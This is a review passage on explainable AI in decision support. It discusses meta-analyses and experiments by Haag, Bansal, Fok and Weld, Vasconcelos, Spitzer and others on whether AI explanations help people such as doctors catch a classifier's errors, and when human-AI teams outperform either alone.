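ILIV-SHAP and the predicted contrasts both rely on other people's answers to estimate what the user knows. This was fairly safe in the house-price experiment, because the researchers had made Feature X meaningless to everyone. Doctors differ much more, and the clinicians in the first study by Chanda and colleagues often disagreed about which features a mark had.

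Suppose most doctors overlook the grey pattern, but the one examining the forearm has already included it in an estimate of 30%. If the pattern is four times as common in melanomas as in moles, counting it again because of a highlight would raise the estimate to 63%. Another doctor may have missed the asymmetry, which isn't highlighted because most doctors notice it.

Buçinca and colleagues trained a model of the average person on 100 answers from 20 people, then tested how well it predicted individuals. It correctly predicted which of two exercises someone would prefer 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also chose the best exercise for about 60% of new characters, while the people it modelled did so for only 30%. Averaging many answers cancels out individual errors, so a model of the average person can choose much better than a typical person does and still be poor at predicting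 that person's mistakes.

A more personal model might help, but the evidence is weak. People learned somewhat more from the predicted contrast than from a random one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). People who saw a contrast with their own answer learned no more than those who saw the predicted contrast. The timing also differed between these two groups, because the first had to answer before seeing any advice. That group also reported feeling less competent at the task.

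Some systems start from what an individual radiologist has recorded, rather than modelling the average person. *RADAR*, described in *Beyond the First Read* (2025), compares a chest X-ray with the radiologist's finished annotations and flags areas that may contain something they missed. On simulated errors, it found 78% of the missed abnormalities, but only 44% of its flags were correct. *CoRaX*, described in *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (2024), also uses a recording of the radiologist's eye movements.

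More simply, a family doctor could tick the features they have already considered, so that the screen highlights only the others. This would take a little time with each patient, and it would work only if the doctor also ticked features they had noticed and dismissed.

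## Do explanations help people catch the machine's errors?

Most kinds of explanation have helped people in some experiments and failed in others. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks to find out what explanations add on average ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted their results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference:

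standardised difference = (average accuracy of one group − average accuracy of the other) / standard deviation of people's accuracy

The standard deviation describes how much accuracy varies from person to person. Suppose doctors each classify 100 skin marks, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 correct answers. A standardised difference of 0.5 then means five more correct answers per doctor. The last column of the table applies this example to Haag's results.

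| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval | Extra marks correct per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 |
| AI with explanations, against AI without them | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 |
| The same, in the studies least prone to bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answer, and the explanation adds little. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had left some participants out of the analysis. Explanations looked most useful in the studies with a high risk of bias, where the average effect was 0.28. Without those studies, the overall effect falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant, meaning it could be due to chance.

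Haag also compared three types of explanation with the AI's answer alone. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show how a case would have to change to get a different answer. Only the first is reliably above zero, but this doesn't show that feature explanations are the best design, because the differences between the three averages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The confidence interval for examples, −0.14 to 0.27, contains the whole interval for features. The averages also come from different tasks, and the same display can help with one task and hinder another. Matched image patches, for instance, helped lay people judge an AI's answers about birds but not about everyday objects.

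### More correct decisions, fewer errors caught

Average accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors, as it did for the doctor who accepted every answer the skin classifier gave. An explanation that makes the AI more persuasive could also raise average accuracy while causing people to miss more of its errors.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked for this effect in three tasks. In earlier experiments, the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 in each condition completed the main task. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT,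 the American law school admission test. They learned the correct answer after each case.

Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the phrases behind its answer reached 88%. In all three tasks, every group with an AI was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not reliably improve accuracy in any of them.

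The overall averages again hid opposite effects. With the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Written reasons had a similar effect on lay people in the dermatology experiment, and the results of the used-car experiment were in the same direction.

The book reviews were an exception. People who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot these errors unaided, and the feedback may have taught them to rely less on the AI. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering law questions.

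People were no more accurate when one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand than when software chose them. Another version of the explanations also showed evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was below about 89%. Seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of reviews fell below that level, and people agreed with the AI less often on those low-confidence answers. But 18 of the 25 answers below that level were right, so extra doubt could lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

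Few people seem to have used the explanations to look for errors. The researchers analysed comments from participants who had explanations. Of these participants, about 5% described using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, and 9% described using them to read the text faster. Explanations may also make the same person less likely to accept wrong advice in one way and more likely in another. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 200 people classified prices. It linked explanations directly to less acceptance of wrong advice, but also to greater trust in the AI, which went with more acceptance of wrong advice.

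### When overruling the AI pays off

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Teams tended to outperform both when the person was the better judge, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

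Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out exactly what a team needs for complementary performance when there are two categories. Suppose a doctor answers first, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision, but never changes an answer that the AI shares. The team's results then differ from the AI's only when the doctor overrules it:

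team's correct answers − AI's correct answers = AI errors overruled − correct AI answers overruled

The team therefore beats the AI only if the doctor is right more often than wrong when overruling it. Likewise, the team beats the doctor alone only if switching to the AI's answer corrects more mistakes than it causes. Campagner and colleagues proved that a team achieves complementary performance exactly when it meets both conditions.

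Teams of a person and an AI did better than either member alone in three of seven sets of clinical data. Several of the seven used a simulated AI. The table compares a failure with a success.

| | Knee scans, simulated AI | Bowel videos, real AI |
|---|---|---|
| Times doctors overruled the AI and were right | 202 | 954 |
| Times doctors overruled the AI and were wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
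| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Doctors with the AI | 77% | 80% |

The doctors sometimes changed an answer that the AI shared, so the first two rows don't account for the whole difference in accuracy.

In all three successes, the doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI, and in all four failures the AI was more accurate. With two categories, the more accurate judge is right in most disagreements, so someone who overrules a better AI at random will usually be wrong. They need a way to identify the cases where the AI is wrong. These data don't show whether explanations help with that, because Campagner and colleagues didn't compare displays with and without explanations.

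### A path through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check, from the case itself, whether the AI's answer is right. Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

For example, suppose an AI classifies a maze as solvable and shows a line from the entrance to the exit. Anyone can check the answer by tracing the line. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, no matter how the AI found it or how often it is wrong about other mazes. Without the line, the person has to solve the maze or trust the AI.

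Many mathematical problems have this property. It may take an extremely long time to find a way to colour a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but it is easy to check a finished colouring. With a conclusive check like this, people don't have to weigh the AI's evidence against their own or worry about counting the same evidence twice.

Even in a maze, people can make only a one-sided check of the line showing the path. If the line crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another may exist. The line's usefulness also depends on the question. If someone has to decide which of three exits is closest, a line to one exit isn't enough. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, though they didn't test this.

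Verifiable answers can make even a poor AI useful. In another of their examples, an AI chooses among 1,000 image categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone can accept the AI's correct answers and handle the other images unaided. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's, their accuracy becomes:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

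To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, people working with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

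This evidence is weaker than the counts make it look. Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the experiments' results were known. One of their five successes also appears to be a trivia experiment that an earlier paper by Bansal, Fok, Weld and others listed among those where the team did worse than the AI alone. The satellite searches for restaurants fit the argument better, because people could examine each tinted place for themselves.

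### Why a skin mark is harder to check

If a program gives an irregular border as its reason for labelling a mark on a patient's forearm "80% melanoma", the doctor can see whether the border is irregular but not whether the mark is melanoma. A laboratory can examine the mark once the doctor has removed it, but the program was supposed to help the doctor decide whether to remove it.

In a similar example from Fok and Weld, a film review praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film is terrible. An AI wrongly classifies the review as positive, and the display highlights the praise. The highlighted words are in the review, so a reader who checks only those words will find nothing wrong.

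An explanation can still expose a serious flaw, as when a heatmap for a skin mark is brightest over violet ink. Fok and Weld give two reasons why exposing such flaws seldom improves decisions overall. First, the AI often makes a mistake for a plausible reason, as with the film review. Second, it can be right for a bad reason, so someone who rejects the explanation may also reject a correct answer. Even a doctor who rightly distrusts the explanation still has to diagnose the mark without its help.

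Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, whether people can verify an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. This is convincing for the maze, where a line drawn by a different program would work just as well. It is less convincing for the skin mark, because a faithful explanation could in principle help the doctor avoid counting shared evidence twice, even if it doesn't let the doctor verify the diagnosis. However, there is little evidence that people can make this adjustment in practice.

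Some errors are impossible to catch at the time. Two people may submit identical loan applications and receive the same prediction, but one repays the loan and the other doesn't. Measures of over-reliance usually count following the AI as a mistake only in the case where the prediction turned out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would alone. Someone who is right 60% of the time and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time has acted sensibly, even when the AI is wrong.

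### The cost of checking

People may also fail to check an answer they could verify. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a strategic choice, made without much conscious thought, rather than an unavoidable bias. People compare the effort and expected benefit of doing the task themselves, checking the AI's answer or simply accepting it.

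In a simplified example, an AI is wrong about one maze in five, and each correct answer pays 50 cents. Someone who accepts every answer loses an average of 10 cents per maze, so checking is worthwhile only if they value the effort at less than 10 cents. An explanation that reduces the effort from 30 cents' worth to 5 would lead them to check, but a reduction to 25 would not.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted on easy mazes, but they did on hard ones, because checking was then much less work than solving the maze. People accepted even fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to follow or when correct answers paid more. In the last study, people also placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand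 or that came with harder mazes.

This may explain some of the disappointing results elsewhere. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an AI's argument about a passage can take as much effort as answering the question yourself. People also seem to check more when the evidence is easy to reach, as it was for the fact-checkers who had the documents in the same window.

But all five studies used mazes, whose answers people can check. Paying people more can encourage them to check an answer, but only when they have a way to do so. The radiologists who saw bare probabilities did no better when they could earn bonuses for accuracy. A marked border helps the doctor find the relevant part of the skin mark faster, but doesn't make it easier to tell whether the mark is a melanoma.

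### Wrong reasons for right answers

A right answer can come with a wrong explanation, especially when a language model writes the explanation separately. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects people's decisions and learning. In their experiment, 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They judged six buildings alone, then 12 with or without help, and then six more alone.

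GPT-4o generated the answers and explanations, and the researchers made sure that every answer was right. The wrong explanations mentioned features visible in the photograph that belonged to a different style from the one in the answer. At the end, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored these descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human graders.

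| What people saw during the 12 judgments | Correct with this help | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| The AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While people had help, they were reliably less accurate with wrong explanations than with correct ones (p = 0.02). Since all the advice was correct, they could lose accuracy only by rejecting it. This is the second problem that Fok and Weld describe, in which a bad explanation makes a correct answer look doubtful.

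Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that wrong explanations impaired people's skill after the AI was gone, but their results only weakly support this. The gap between 63.3% and 72.5% could be due to chance (p = 0.085), and people who had seen only the AI's answer scored about the same as those with wrong explanations. People who saw wrong explanations still improved by about 11 percentage points from the first test to the last, compared with about 14 for the other two groups with an AI. They may have missed some of the benefit of a good explanation without becoming worse at the task. The final test came straight after the training, so it can't show whether any harm lasts.

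Wrong explanations had a somewhat clearer effect on people's understanding. People who saw them described the styles less accurately than those who saw only the AI's answer (p = 0.046), though not reliably less accurately than those who had no AI. Similarly, a trainee doctor could learn to recognise many melanomas with a program's help but get a false idea of how they differ from moles.

An explanation that doesn't match the AI's answer can sometimes protect people from an error. In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues asked 136 people to identify birds before and after seeing an AI's answer. A short test classed 83 of them as experts. The AI misidentified half of the birds. Its explanation was either a short text or three photographs of similar birds, and half of the explanations didn't match the species it had named.

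When experts had the right answer before seeing a wrong one from the AI, they kept their own only 29% of the time when the photographs matched the AI's answer, compared with 57% when the photographs didn't match. Three consistent photographs made the wrong species look well supported, while a mixture of species gave experts reason to doubt it. The researchers found no such effect among experts who saw text.

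But mismatched photographs also made people less likely to follow right answers. Beginners identified 36.7% of birds correctly with mismatched photographs and 49.3% with matching ones. In this experiment, people couldn't use a mismatch to tell whether an answer was right, because mismatches were equally common with right and wrong answers. Outside the laboratory, a mismatch might be a useful warning of an error.

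### Puzzles and law questions

The most useful kind of explanation may depend on who sees it. Farmer and Ho (2025) found that in a geography-guessing task, the effect of different explanations varied with people's experience and with the personality trait of openness (*Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*).

Whether explanations help people catch errors may also depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several displays on law school admission questions and on visual puzzles in which people had to work out which panel was missing from a pattern of shapes.

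In a first study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a heatmap or written reasons. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and stayed almost the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence, however, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation.

Two more studies assigned 20 people to each display and used an AI that was right 60% of the time. The table shows how often people followed the AI's right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the correct one.

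| Display | Puzzles: right answers followed | Puzzles: errors corrected | Law questions: right answers followed | Law questions: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with written reasons from a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer with a probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, the displays didn't differ reliably in any of these respects. People who saw written reasons corrected the smallest share of the AI's errors, but the differences between displays fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). A simulated rule that used the AI's answer when the AI was confident and the person's answer otherwise would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities. The rule resembles the proposals to divide cases between people and AI.

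On the law questions, people given written reasons were right 72.5% of the time, reliably more often than people who saw only the AI's answer (48.5%). They were the only group to beat the AI, which was right 60% of the time. The reasons helped them use the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones, which explanations have rarely done in other experiments.

The verifiability argument may explain this. People can compare each step of a written argument with the text of a law question, but a description of shapes may be harder to check against a puzzle. However, Bansal and colleagues found no overall benefit from written reasons on the same kind of law question. When Cohen and colleagues reused the expert-written reasons from that study, people were right only 55.5% of the time.

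The comparison between the tasks is also uncertain because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles, while ChatGPT-5, a newer model, wrote those for the law questions and may have written better ones. The paper gives identical test results for accuracy and for corrected errors on the law questions. One of them is probably a mistake, which makes it harder to judge how reliable the improvement in catching errors is. Even with the best display, people left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.
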